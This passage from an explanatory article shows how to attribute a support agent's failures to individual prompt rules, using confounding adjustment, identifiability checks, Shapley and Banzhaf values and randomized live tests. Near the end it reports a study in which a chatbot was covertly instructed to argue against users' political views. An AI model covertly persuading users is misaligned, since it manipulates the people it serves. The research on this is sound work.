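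Choosing only successful cases causes a similar problem. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. Some tests score only correct answers, which overrepresents easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The model answers 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones correctly, and its reasoning is faithful on 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Its reasoning is then faithful in 60% of all cases, but in 66% of those it answers correctly. In the study's data, differences in difficulty accounted for 22% to 43% of the observed gap.

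### Adjusting for something the rule changed

Adjusting for anger was right when the reviewer judged it before the decision, but adjusting for anger measured afterwards can hide a harmful rule.

Suppose the photo rule annoys people. By the end of the conversation, 40% of customers the agent asked for a picture are angry, compared with 10% of similar customers it didn't ask. Angry customers complain 4% of the time and calm ones 0.2% of the time. The complaint rate is then about 1.7% with the rule and 0.6% without it. But if the analyst compares only customers who ended up equally angry, the rates are identical and the rule looks harmless, because the comparison removes the rule's effect on anger, which is how it causes complaints.

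The rule can even appear to help. Some customers who were angry without being asked for a photo may have had a more serious problem, such as a missing order, and so may complain more. Among angry customers, those who were asked for a photo would then have the lower complaint rate. A well-known case from medicine works the same way. Among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the others. Smoking is still harmful, but babies who are small for another reason may have a more dangerous condition.

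It isn't always clear whether a variable came before or after the factor being studied. Yu and colleagues compared Copilot pull requests that had similar numbers of commits, because many of the one-commit requests were drafts. But a human co-author may improve the work by adding commits. If so, the comparison removed part of the benefit of co-authorship that they were looking for.

### Bad luck

Suppose customers of two restaurants each ask an AI agent whether a curry contains peanuts. Each restaurant's current ingredient list says it doesn't, and the agent tells them so. But one restaurant added peanuts to its recipe that morning without updating the list, and its customer falls ill. The agent made the same decision on the same information in both cases, but a reviewer who knows about the illness will probably judge the reply to that customer more harshly, which is known as outcome bias.

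Judging decisions by their outcomes can also excuse bad ones. If the agent had guessed the ingredients and nobody had fallen ill, there would be no bad outcome to investigate, although the next guess could be dangerous.

The company can ask reviewers to judge the decision before they learn how it turned out, using only what the agent knew at the time. It should record this judgment separately from the outcome. The ill customer's case still counts as a bad outcome because the harm was real. Bad luck of this kind is unlikely to change a rule's rate much over 10,000 exposures, but two unlucky cases in 200 exposures add one percentage point.

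### The rule that wasn't there

A log can link failures only to rules that exist. Suppose 30 customers a month receive a stranger's order, and the company has no rule for this. The agent applies the photo rule and asks for a picture, which shows the stranger's address on the label. Every complaint counts against the photo rule. Deleting that rule would stop the requests for pictures, but still nobody would tell the stranger or the restaurant about the mistake.

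Programmers have the same trouble with a missing line of code, because a ranking can only include lines that exist. If a group of similar failures persists in replays no matter which rule the company removes, a rule may be missing. The company can then draft a new rule and replay the cases with it.

Such gaps may be common. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without skills, which are written instructions for a type of task, in nearly 6,000 runs on office work. Some tasks failed only with the skills, so the instructions did cause harm. But many others failed either way. Most of the remaining errors came from failing to work from the right information or to check the result, and the skills gave too little guidance on both. They focused on procedure, the least common source of failure.

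### Regression and propensity scores

Dividing customers into groups becomes impractical when there are many differences to consider. Ten yes-or-no facts about each customer produce 1,024 possible groups, and many would contain no decision made with the rule. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* lists regression and propensity weighting among the alternatives.

A regression estimates the effect of the rule and the other facts together. For flags, a common form is:

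*log-odds of a flag = a + b × rule + c × anger + d × order value + …*

Here *b* is the estimated effect of the rule among customers who are alike in the other listed respects. For groups with few customers, the model's estimates rely on the assumption that the effects combine in the same way in every group.

A propensity score is the probability that the agent would apply the rule to a customer with certain characteristics. In the example, it is 75% for angry customers and 1.1% for calm ones. The analyst divides each flag under the rule by its score:

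*298 ÷ 0.75 + 2 ÷ 0.01136 ≈ 573 flags*

Standardization gave the same answer, but a propensity score can combine dozens of characteristics into one number. It also shows where the estimate is weak, since each calm customer with the rule counts as 88 people.

Neither method can correct for something that isn't in the log. If the missing orders explain the difference and nobody recorded them, a regression with 40 other variables may still give the wrong answer, with a narrow interval that makes it look reliable.

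A regression can also hide a lack of comparable cases. Suppose the agent applies the de-escalation rule to every customer with an anger score above seven and to nobody else. The log then contains no customers above seven who were handled without the rule, but the regression will still produce an estimate by extending the trend from calmer customers. In *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*, Baah, Podgurski and Harrold identify this lack of overlap as a problem for finding faults in software. Before running a regression, the company should count the decisions with and without the rule at each anger score.

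Good prediction is also a poor guide to causes. Liblit and colleagues had earlier used a regression to find the conditions that best predicted crashes. On the plagiarism detector, none of the regression's top ten conditions was a good general guide to a single bug. Several showed only that the user had typed a long command, which made every kind of bug more likely. A model that predicts complaints about the delivery agent might similarly pick out long conversations.

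The company has to choose the adjustments separately for each rule it suspects, rather than put all 50 rules into one regression and blame the one with the largest coefficient. For example, the de-escalation rule may lead the agent to offer a refund, which then brings in the small-refund rule. Adjusting for the small-refund rule would hide that part of the de-escalation rule's effect. But an analyst studying the small-refund rule might need to adjust for the de-escalation rule.

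## When can the logs not tell two rules apart?

To adjust for confounding, an analyst needs decisions made with a rule and comparable decisions made without it. Even a very large log can lack these. Suppose the delivery company writes two lessons for late orders. One tells the agent to give a new arrival time, and the other tells it to offer a €2 voucher. The software always includes both in the prompt or leaves both out. Comparable late orders end badly 3% of the time with the pair and 1% without it.

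Together, the voucher lesson and the arrival-time lesson add two percentage points. Either lesson may account for all of that, or one may add three points while the other prevents one. The log would be the same in each case. With ten times as many decisions, the company would know the total more precisely but still couldn't tell how much each lesson contributes.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would lead to different data. The pair's combined effect is identifiable here, but the separate effects aren't. Serving one lesson alone would make them identifiable, though a few such decisions wouldn't help much. If 20 decisions with only the voucher lesson all turned out fine, the true rate of bad outcomes could still plausibly be as high as 15%.

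### Drawing the same number of rules every time

Some agents have too many lessons to fit in one prompt. Their software stores the lessons and, for each decision, retrieves the *k* lessons that best match the case. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that if *k* never changes, the log can't determine how much any lesson adds to the outcome, however many decisions it contains. This is true even though the selection changes from case to case.

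The simplest case has four rules, A to D, and every decision draws two of them. Assume that each rule adds a fixed amount to a baseline, which is the bad-outcome rate with no rules at all:

*rate for a pair = baseline + value of one rule + value of the other*

Suppose the log contains thousands of decisions for each of the six pairs, with bad-outcome rates of 2% for AB, 3% for AC, 4% for AD, 4% for BC, 5% for BD and 6% for CD. Both of these explanations fit all six rates perfectly:

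| | Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule B causes failures | 1% | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Rule B has no effect | 3% | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

Infinitely many other combinations of rule values and baseline fit the log equally well. If we raise every rule's value by *s* and lower the baseline by 2*s*, each decision's predicted rate changes by *s* + *s* − 2*s* = 0, because each decision contains exactly two rules. Since this holds for any *s*, we can't determine any rule's value from the log. If every decision draws *k* rules, lowering the baseline by *ks* has the same effect.

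A rate can't be negative, so *s* must be between −3.5 and 0.5 in this example. Rule B could still have any effect from preventing 2.5 points of failures to causing 1.5 points.

The differences between rules are the same for every *s*, so B is one point worse than A in both rows. If the software always fills two places, another rule will replace B if the company deletes it, so the difference may be all the company needs. But the log can't show whether B is worse than having no rule in that place. Behnam mentions that research on recommendation lists uses the same counts and ignores the undetermined part, because that part doesn't affect how well a method of choosing lists performs.

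Serving a single rule would show which explanation is correct. Rule A alone would lead to bad outcomes 1% of the time under the explanation in the top row and 2% of the time under the other. If the effects of rules simply add up, the log must include at least two different selection sizes to determine every value. If pairs of rules can also have joint effects, it must include at least three.

### Why a regression still gives an answer

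An analyst who runs a regression on the four-rule log will probably get a number for every rule. Since many solutions fit equally well, the software has to choose one. Ridge regression, a common method, prefers solutions with small numbers. With a very small penalty on large numbers, it would return about:

| What the penalty covers | Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline and the four values | 2% | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
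| The four values only | 4% | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

Rule B looks harmful with one setting and helpful with the other, and more data wouldn't change that. Behnam warns that the output doesn't reveal the problem, because the estimate and its standard error look the same as they would if the log did determine the value.

Behnam's method, LEDGER, therefore checks what the log determines before it estimates anything. It builds a table **X** with one row per decision, a column of ones for the baseline, and a column for each entry that contains 1 when the software retrieved that entry and 0 otherwise. It then looks for invisible changes, which are adjustments **h** to the baseline and the values that alter no prediction:

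***Xh** = 0*

LEDGER reports an estimate of an entry's value, with a confidence interval, only if every invisible change leaves that value unchanged. In the four-rule example, **h** = (−2, 1, 1, 1, 1) changes all four rules' values, so LEDGER would mark them all as undetermined. It merges entries that always appear together and, where possible, estimates their total.

When effects are additive, the check needs only the number of decisions, how often each entry appeared, and how often each pair appeared together. It doesn't use outcomes, so a company could run it before paying anyone to review decisions.

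### How much do real logs determine?

Behnam applied the check to fourteen standard benchmarks for agents with memory, in 55 configurations. The logs didn't determine the value of any memory. This follows from the theorem, because within each document, conversation or other context, every question retrieved the same number of memories. Twelve of the benchmarks also split their memories into separate stores. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, each question has about ten paragraphs of its own and comes up once. Even if the number of paragraphs retrieved varied, the log could determine the value of at most one of them. The finding doesn't undermine the benchmarks' use for measuring how accurate answers are.

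To test a remedy, Behnam put the paragraphs for 300 HotpotQA questions into one store of 2,971 entries and ran every question 24 times, choosing at random whether to retrieve three, five or eight entries. Varying only the number of entries determined a 0.001 share of the values, because the top three entries are always among the top five and top eight. LEDGER's retrieval rule also gives about 40% of the places to the entries the agent has retrieved least often among the 20 most relevant. This raised the determined share to 0.797.

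The change lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on 1,600 other questions (95% interval 0.9 to 4.2). Behnam had registered a prediction that it would barely reduce accuracy, and withdrew it. The loss came from questions where ordinary retrieval had already found all the evidence, because replacing an entry could then only do harm. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations where ordinary retrieval finds just 24% of the evidence, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. But in two of those conversations, the determined share rose only from 0.193 to 0.321, so the large gain on HotpotQA may not be typical.

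A determined value can still be very uncertain. The HotpotQA log has 7,200 retrievals of about five entries each, so the average entry appears only about 13 times. Confounding can also remain because the software chooses entries to suit the question, and some questions are harder than others.

### When the result applies to rules

The proof also applies when the entries aren't memories, such as when an agent's software picks the five most relevant rules for each case. It would still apply if the company kept a separate store of rules for each city and retrieved five in one city and eight in another, because the number retrieved never changes within a city.

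The delivery agent has its whole rulebook in every prompt, so the company has to compare decisions by which rules applied. The number of rules that apply varies. A question about opening hours may fall under none, while the angry customer with the crushed dessert fell under three. The fixed-number argument therefore doesn't hold here, and the company may be able to determine separate values from the log.

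The company cannot use its logs to separate the effects of two rules that always apply to the same cases. If it added a rule to ask injured customers whether they need a doctor, that rule would apply to the same cases as the injury hand-over rule. The company would have to change the prompt to separate their effects.

### Two rules that cause failures together

The four-rule example left out interactions between rules, where one rule's effect depends on which others are present. Suppose one rule is to refund a missing item and another is to send a replacement. Either is fine alone, but with both in the prompt, some customers get the item and the money. The small-refund and late-order rules interact differently, since either one is enough to make the agent pay an unjustified claim.

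Suppose the bad-outcome rates for the relevant cases are:

| Rules in the prompt | Failures need both rules | Either rule is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% |
| Rule A only | 1% | 9% |
| Rule B only | 1% | 9% |
| Both | 9% | 9% |

The two columns match in the "neither" row and in the "both" row. If the company always served either both rules or neither, it couldn't tell from its log which kind of interaction it had.

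Leave-one-out applies the but-for test to a failure rate by removing one rule from the full set and measuring the change. If failures need both rules, each rule gets eight points of blame, 16 in total, although the two rules together add only eight points to the rate. If either rule alone is enough to cause the failures, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero.

Both results are calculated correctly. Leave-one-out measures what would happen if the company deleted one rule and kept the others. The effects of separate deletions needn't add up, because deleting either A or B would remove the same eight points of failures, and the company can't remove those failures twice.

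### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole effect among the rules. A rule's Shapley value is how much the failure rate changes when that rule is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the rules one at a time, starting with none.

| Order | Failures need both rules | Either rule is enough |
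|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A adds 0, B adds 8 | A adds 8, B adds 0 |
| B, then A | B adds 0, A adds 8 | B adds 8, A adds 0 |
| Shapley values | A 4, B 4 | A 4, B 4 |

For *n* rules, the formula for rule *i* is:

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]*

The sum covers every set *S* of the other rules, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of rules in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the failure rate when the prompt contains only those rules. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the rules in which exactly the rules in *S* come before *i*.

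*Compositional RL* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide credit among cooperating models, and lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets. The shares add up to the whole, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and when two problems are combined, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the separate problems.

These are reasonable conditions for a fair division, but the company can't use the division to decide what to repair, because both kinds of interaction give four and four. Changing one rule is enough when failures need both, but the company has to change both when either rule alone can cause a failure.

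A rule with a Shapley value of zero may still be unsafe to delete. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) gives an example of a feature with a value of zero whose removal changes the result, because its effects in different combinations cancel out. The same could happen with two rules that each raise the failure rate from 1% to 9% alone but leave it at 1% together. Each would have a value of zero, yet deleting either one would raise the failure rate to 9%.

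### How Banzhaf values differ

The Banzhaf value also averages a rule's effect over combinations of the other rules, but it gives every combination equal weight:

*βᵢ = average of [ v(S and i) − v(S) ] over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets S of the other rules*

The Banzhaf value measures how much a rule would add, on average, if a coin toss decided whether to include each of the other rules. This is useful when the company doesn't yet know which other rules it will keep. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) calculates exact Banzhaf values for four fields of a prompt and notes that these values don't generally add up to the total effect.

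With two rules, Shapley and Banzhaf values are always the same. They can differ with three. Suppose three rules together add eight points of failures:

| The eight points appear when the prompt contains | Leave-one-out, each rule (total) | Shapley, each rule (total) | Banzhaf, each rule (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 8 (24) | 2.7 (8) | 2 (6) |
| At least two of them | 0 (0) | 2.7 (8) | 4 (12) |
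| At least one of them | 0 (0) | 2.7 (8) | 2 (6) |

A company that reported the "share of failures caused" by each rule without naming its method could publish any of these figures. Reporting the failure rate for each combination of rules would be clearer, if there are few enough rules to do so.

### Measuring the value of real rules

With 50 rules, leave-one-out requires testing the full prompt and 50 versions, each missing one rule. Exact Shapley values would require testing more than a quadrillion combinations of rules, so researchers estimate them from a sample.

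In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for agents' skills, which can contain examples and scripts as well as instructions. For a skill with 50 parts, running two versions of the test on 40 tasks with only ten random orders would take 40,800 agent runs. Their method uses eight tasks for each order and stops adding parts once the score matches that of the full skill. By their formula, this takes about 1,900 runs.

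They also avoid combinations that make no sense. If one rule refers to "the limit defined above" and the test deletes the definition, any failure may come from the broken reference. Their software maps such dependencies first, then tests only sets in which every remaining part's dependencies are also present. A company that deletes rules for a replay should check for the same problem.

*Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates Shapley values for if-then rules that a model wrote after attempting science and math problems. The system gives the model different subsets of the rules, checks each answer, and later favors rules with higher values when it retrieves them. Compared with choosing rules by similarity alone, this improved Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 0.6, 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points on three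 benchmarks.

The individual values may be less reliable than those gains suggest. The calculation counts every untested subset as a wrong answer, so a rule with no effect can gain credit when adding it turns an untested subset into a tested one that produced a correct answer. Each subset also gets only one run per problem, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in the answers can make a rule with a small effect look helpful or harmful. *llmSHAP* (2025) adds that random outputs can break some of the conditions that Shapley values normally meet. For example, two identical rules could get different shares.

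### How common are interactions?

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to an agent: planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. This was few enough to calculate exact Shapley values. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, scored from 0 to 1, tools had a Shapley value of +0.177 and planning had −0.029. In repeated tests, the agent scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions.

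A model that added up five separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in the scores, even though some parts hurt in one combination and helped in another. Adding interactions between pairs to the model made its predictions for left-out combinations worse. Liu concludes that an operator can assess these parts independently.

That seems too strong for rules in general. Tools accounted for 70% of the total size of the Shapley values, so a simple model could fit well even if the four smaller parts interacted a lot. Also, 32 scores are very few for estimating ten pair effects along with the other effects. The values also depended on the model. In single runs on HotpotQA, adding self-reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B model's by the same amount. A company that changes its model should measure its rules again.

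### What takes the removed rule's place?

Deleting a rule removes its content but also shortens the prompt, which may help the agent follow the remaining rules. Li and colleagues therefore measure each part twice, once by deleting it and once by replacing it with neutral text of the same length. If deleting a rule changes nothing but replacing it with filler makes the agent worse, the rule's length hurts as much as its content helps, and the company should shorten it. This reading assumes that the filler has no effect beyond its length.

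In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of replacement can greatly affect how responsibility is divided. They studied teams of four to six AI agents by deleting one or more members, changing their models or improving their prompts. In a planning game, deleting agents put most of the responsibility on a few members, such as the coordinator, which the team couldn't work without. Changing the members' models spread responsibility much more evenly. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, teams with a coordinator scored 0.58 for deletion and 0.93 for a change of model.

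The judge model was a poor substitute for a real test. In the planning game, 30% to 52% of its predictions were wrong, mostly because it predicted success where the team failed. Better models didn't consistently improve the predictions.

Leave-one-out often ranked the agents much as Shapley values did, and used between a twelfth and a half as many tokens. The rankings agreed less on a test of office tasks where two agents had the same role. Removing either one had little effect because the other could do its work, so leave-one-out gave most of the agents scores near zero. A rulebook with several overlapping refund rules would probably cause the same problem.

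Lu and colleagues also used the scores to choose which agent's prompt to improve. Teams succeeded 44.2% of the time when Shapley values based on deletion determined the choice, and 48.0% when a leave-one-out test of the improved prompts did. An agent essential to the team isn't necessarily the one with the most room for improvement.

The delivery company should likewise test the change it plans to make. If it deletes the small-refund rule, the photo rule takes over the small claims, so the test measures how much better or worse the results are when the company asks for a photo. That test won't show whether keeping the small-refund rule but limiting it to three claims per account would be enough.

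## What does switching rules on and off at random show?

Logs have two weaknesses. The delivery agent chooses when to apply the de-escalation rule, so the customers who get it differ from the rest, and some rules always appear together. An operator can solve both problems by having the software include or omit each rule in the prompt at random, independently of the others.

In the log, the agent applied the de-escalation rule to 75% of angry customers and about 1% of calm ones. If the software instead serves the rule to a random half of all customers, about half of the angry ones and half of the calm ones get it. The customers who get the rule and those who don't will be alike on average in everything else, including how many have missing orders and things nobody recorded. If the two groups' flag rates differ by more than chance would explain, the rule is the cause.

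Separate coin tosses also create combinations that are missing from the log. The company always served the arrival-time lesson and the voucher lesson together, so it knew only that the pair raised bad outcomes from 1% to 3%. A coin toss for each lesson produces four groups of about equal size, and the result might be:

| | No voucher lesson | Voucher lesson |
|---|---|---|
| No arrival-time lesson | 1.0% | 3.5% |
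| Arrival-time lesson | 0.5% | 3.0% |

The voucher lesson adds 2.5 points, and the arrival-time lesson prevents half a point. The prompt also contains between zero and two lessons, which avoids the problem with software that always retrieves the same number of lessons.

The analyst has to keep every customer in the group that the coin toss chose, even if the agent ignored the rule. If the analyst dropped the conversations in which the agent had the de-escalation rule but didn't use it, the remaining customers would be angrier than those in the other group, and the confounding would return. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving the agent a rule, whether or not the agent follows it. If that effect is zero, the rule may be useless, or the agent may not be following it.

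### Testing lessons in blocks

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used random inclusion to test playbooks, collections of lessons that agents write for themselves. Some playbooks came from ACE, which counts how often each lesson seemed helpful or harmful, and others from Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites the whole playbook after each batch of tasks. Three open models, two Qwen and one Gemma, operated simulated apps, shopped in a simulated web store and did chores in a household described in text. The study covered 19 combinations of memory system, model, benchmark and feedback, with three playbooks for each.

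Their method, Randomized Block Curation, groups a playbook's lessons by topic into eight blocks. Before each attempt at a practice task, the software includes each block with a probability of one half. After 600 to 684 attempts, it estimates:

*effect of a block = average success with the block − average success without it*

This is the block's Banzhaf value, its average effect over all combinations of the other blocks, so the estimate doesn't require the blocks' effects to be additive.

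The precision of the estimate depends on the number of attempts, *n*, and on σ², the variance of the success score on a given task. About *n*/2 attempts include the block and *n*/2 don't, so the variance of the difference is:

*σ² ÷ (n/2) + σ² ÷ (n/2) = 4σ²/n*

Each attempt contributes to all eight estimates. Testing the full playbook against eight versions that each lack one block would divide the attempts among nine versions, and the variance of each estimate would be 18σ²/*n*. The researchers would need 4.5 times as many attempts for the same precision.

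If a task can only succeed or fail, σ² is at most 0.25. With 600 attempts, the 95% interval extends up to eight percentage points either side of the estimate. That is narrow enough to detect the effect of a block that changes the success rate by 15 points, but a single lesson rarely has such a large effect. Narrowing the interval to one point either side could take about 38,000 attempts, which is why the researchers tested blocks.

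The method estimates each block's effect with a regression that gives each task its own baseline, so that hard tasks don't distort the comparison. It then keeps the blocks with positive estimates, starting with the highest, up to 40% of the playbook's original length.

A block can look good by luck, and blocks that help separately may not help together. The method therefore ends with fresh attempts at the practice tasks, comparing the three shortened playbooks, the three whole ones and no playbook. It uses whichever option scores highest. The researchers measured the final results on other tasks that had not been used to make these choices.

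### The lesson with 123 helpful tags

Whole playbooks had very unpredictable effects. With the larger Qwen model on the app tasks, one playbook lowered success by 69.6 points compared with using no playbook. Chance differences in how the system wrote a playbook could decide whether it helped. In another setting, the same procedure produced three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders. They scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, compared with 78.4 for no playbook.

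The agent's own judgment predicted these effects poorly. Over 81 blocks, ACE's tags had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean that both ranked the blocks in the same order.

One lesson in the agent's playbook was to always supply an answer when ending a task. The system tagged this lesson as helpful 123 times and never as harmful, but it belonged to the playbook's most harmful block, which lowered success by an estimated 31.8 points.

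Many of the tasks expect no answer, and giving one can make the agent fail them. The agent gave an answer on 69.0% of these tasks with the block in its prompt and on 37.5% without it. Every task ends with the same step, so the model that writes and tags the lessons tagged this one across the tasks. When the model also received the results of the individual checks, it wrote no such lesson.

The block contained 14 lessons, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm this lesson did alone. But the unwanted answers are a plausible cause, and the harmful blocks in two other app settings contained the same kind of advice. In the web store, the smaller Qwen model did worse with a block of lessons about checking products carefully, buying something in 27.0% of attempts with the block and 38.5% without it.

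### How much the measurements helped

Pham and colleagues report these averages across the 19 settings:

| What the agent received | Success (0–100) |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| The whole playbook | 55.5 |
| Lessons chosen by the system's own judgment | 53.8 |
| The best whole playbook or none, chosen by testing | 66.4 |
| Randomized Block Curation | 66.9 |

Most of the improvement came from testing whole playbooks and choosing the best one. Measuring the blocks added only half a point on average. It added 1.1 points for ACE but slightly lowered the average for Dynamic Cheatsheet, whose lessons are harder to separate.

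Measuring blocks helped more when ACE's playbooks grew longer. Across nine settings with up to ten passes over the training tasks, it beat choosing among whole playbooks by 3.1 points on average. In one setting, every whole playbook looked worse than none, so choosing among them gave 78.4, while measuring blocks turned up enough useful ones to reach 84.9.

The delivery company has one official rulebook, so it can't choose among three. A more relevant result for such a company comes from shortening a single playbook using the measured effects, without the final choice. Average success was then 61.6, about six points higher than with the whole playbook.

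The benchmark tasks also had outcomes that a program could check. On the app tasks, the researchers replaced those outcomes with a model's opinion of whether the agent had reached its goal. The playbooks selected this way failed with both Qwen models, even when a different model did the judging. A delivery company has no program that can tell whether a refund was justified, so it would need reviewers to confirm the outcomes.

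The study included only three open models and no real users. Even with the final check, the chosen playbook did worse than no playbook in two Dynamic Cheatsheet settings, by up to 7.1 points. The researchers attribute most of this to differences between the practice tasks and the final ones. A company that practices on last year's complaints could have the same problem.

### How long would a live test take?

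The same variance formula gives the number of decisions needed for a test with real customers. The usual goal is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% threshold. For that, the difference *d* has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the square root of 4σ²/*n*. Solving for the total number of decisions gives:

*n = 4σ² × (2.8 ÷ d)²*

Suppose the flag rate is 0.5% with a rule and 1.0% without it. Then *d* is 0.005, and σ², the average of *rate × (1 − rate)* for the two groups, is about 0.0074. The test needs about 9,300 decisions, or 4,700 in each group. If the rule applies to 1,000 decisions a month, the test takes over nine months.

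| Flag rates to tell apart | Decisions per arm | Time at 10,000 decisions a month | At 1,000 | At 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 2.0% | 860 | 5 days | 7 weeks | 9 months |
| 0.5% and 1.0% | 4,700 | 4 weeks | 9 months | 4 years |
| 0.5% and 0.75% | 15,600 | 3 months | 2.6 years | 13 years |

The small-refund rule has 10,000 exposures a month, so the company could test it fairly quickly. The injury hand-over rule has only 200, so that test would take longer. The company also has to add the follow-up window for late complaints to the length of either test.

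These figures count only decisions to which the rule applies. Suppose the company instead compared all 100,000 monthly decisions, and a rule covered 1,000 of them. Doubling the flag rate on those 1,000 from 0.5% to 1.0% would raise the agent's overall rate only from 0.600% to 0.605%, and detecting that would take about 38 million decisions per group. A reviewer or judge model should therefore decide whether the rule applies, using only what happened before the decision and without knowing which group the customer is in.

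A cautious company might remove the rule for only a tenth of customers, in which case the test needs roughly 26,000 decisions instead of 9,300. The 4 in the formula is the value of 1 ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)] at *p* = 0.5, where *p* is the share of customers with the rule. At *p* = 0.9, that value rises to about 11.

Several decisions for the same customer also provide less information than the same number for different customers. If each customer contributes four decisions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many decisions as it would with one per customer.

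The company can test many rules on the same decisions by switching each rule on or off at random, independently of the others. But with 50 rules, it also has to guard against false alarms, and using the Bonferroni threshold to do so would roughly double the number of decisions needed.

A test can also take so long that its result is out of date. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic removed 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, after finding that its newer Fable 5 models worked better with a shorter one. If the delivery company changes models during a nine-month test, it may learn the effect of a rule on a model it no longer uses.

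### Live tests of single instructions

Khan Academy has published unusually detailed results from live tests of its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, report more than 40 experiments in five months. They first check a change offline, for example on 63 old conversations in which the tutor had wrongly given away the answer. The software then randomly assigns live conversations to the old or new version, usually for one to two weeks. Some of the changes were short instructions to the tutor or to a second model that checks the math:

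| Change | Relative effect, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Tell the math checker to aim for under 50 words | Full reply arrives 32.7% sooner (±1.0) |
| Limit the math checker's advice to the tutor | Tutor gives away the answer 85.5% less often (±5.6), but students' cognitive engagement falls by 18.1% (±7.5) |
| Add the student's skill level and ask the tutor to tailor its style | Tutor gives away the answer 55.2% less often (±7.4) |
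| Add the student's recent attempts, with a similar instruction | Students get the next problem right 3.4% more often (±3.8) |

Limiting the math checker's advice improved one outcome but reduced engagement. The researchers think engagement fell because students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it. An operator who measured only one of these outcomes would have a misleading picture of the change. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Khan Academy reports a 50% reduction on its blog for what appears to be the same test.

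The last test covered 608,000 conversations, yet the interval for its effect includes zero. Khan Academy still lists it as a success. It adopts a change if its testing software gives the new version more than a 95% chance of being better and no important secondary measure gets worse. If 40 changes had no effect, about two would pass the 95% requirement by luck.

Randomly assigning both versions of a prompt over the same period prevents a change in who is using the system from looking like an effect of the prompt. Khanmigo's main measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because the students who worked during the holidays were more motivated. A before-and-after comparison could have made a new prompt look responsible for that improvement.

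A short test can still overstate a rule's lasting benefit. Udeshi and colleagues found that students soon learned new ways to get the answer out of the tutor, which undid part of the improvement. Customers might similarly learn to get around a new refund rule.

Most Khanmigo tests assign each conversation to a version, so the same student can get both. If the delivery company tested its photo rule this way, a customer asked for a photo could start a new conversation and get the money without one. The company should therefore assign each customer to one version. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes customer support experiments that do this. The researchers also checked that the groups had similar traffic and escalation rates before the test began, though they were comparing ways of automating support, not individual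 rules. According to OpenAI, Intercom, which sells an AI support agent, compares models in live tests of resolution rates and customer satisfaction.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the effect of adding one instruction to a chatbot built for the study. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified version. The instruction changed attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069.

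However, 40% of the people whose chatbot had the instruction never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the instruction affected only the other 60%, its average effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The instruction's overall effect could therefore be small mainly because it rarely applied, and the same could be true of a rule in a support agent's prompt.

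Smaller services can detect only large effects. In *Persuasive or Neutral?*, Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested an enthusiastic tone, a neutral tone and no tone instruction on 282 users of a travel-planning service between November 2024 and April 2025. Users bought more subscriptions with either tone than with no tone instruction. A test with about 94 users per group would usually detect a rise in purchases from 5% to 18%, but detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430 per group.

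### Rules that real customers can't go without

If the company switched off the injury hand-over rule for a random half of injured customers, the AI would handle about 100 reports a month without the instruction to involve a human. The company would have to continue for almost four years to tell a flag rate of 0.5% from one of 1.0%. It already has good reason to expect that some of these customers would be worse off, and a later refund can't undo a serious injury. The company also shouldn't switch off rules about allergens or identity checks for real customers, or any rule that the law requires.

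An experiment is easier to justify when the company doesn't know which version is better and can repair the likely harm. It could test the photo rule on small claims and pay back any customer the agent wrongly refused. Khan Academy watches for signs such as server errors so it can stop a failing test. When a rule could cause injuries, though, a statistical alarm would come only after several people had been hurt.

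Replaying stored conversations is a safer way to test the hand-over rule, because no customer receives the replies. The company can take the month's 200 injury reports, include or remove each rule at random, and count how often the agent calls a human. It can repeat each case many times, so it doesn't have to wait for more injuries.

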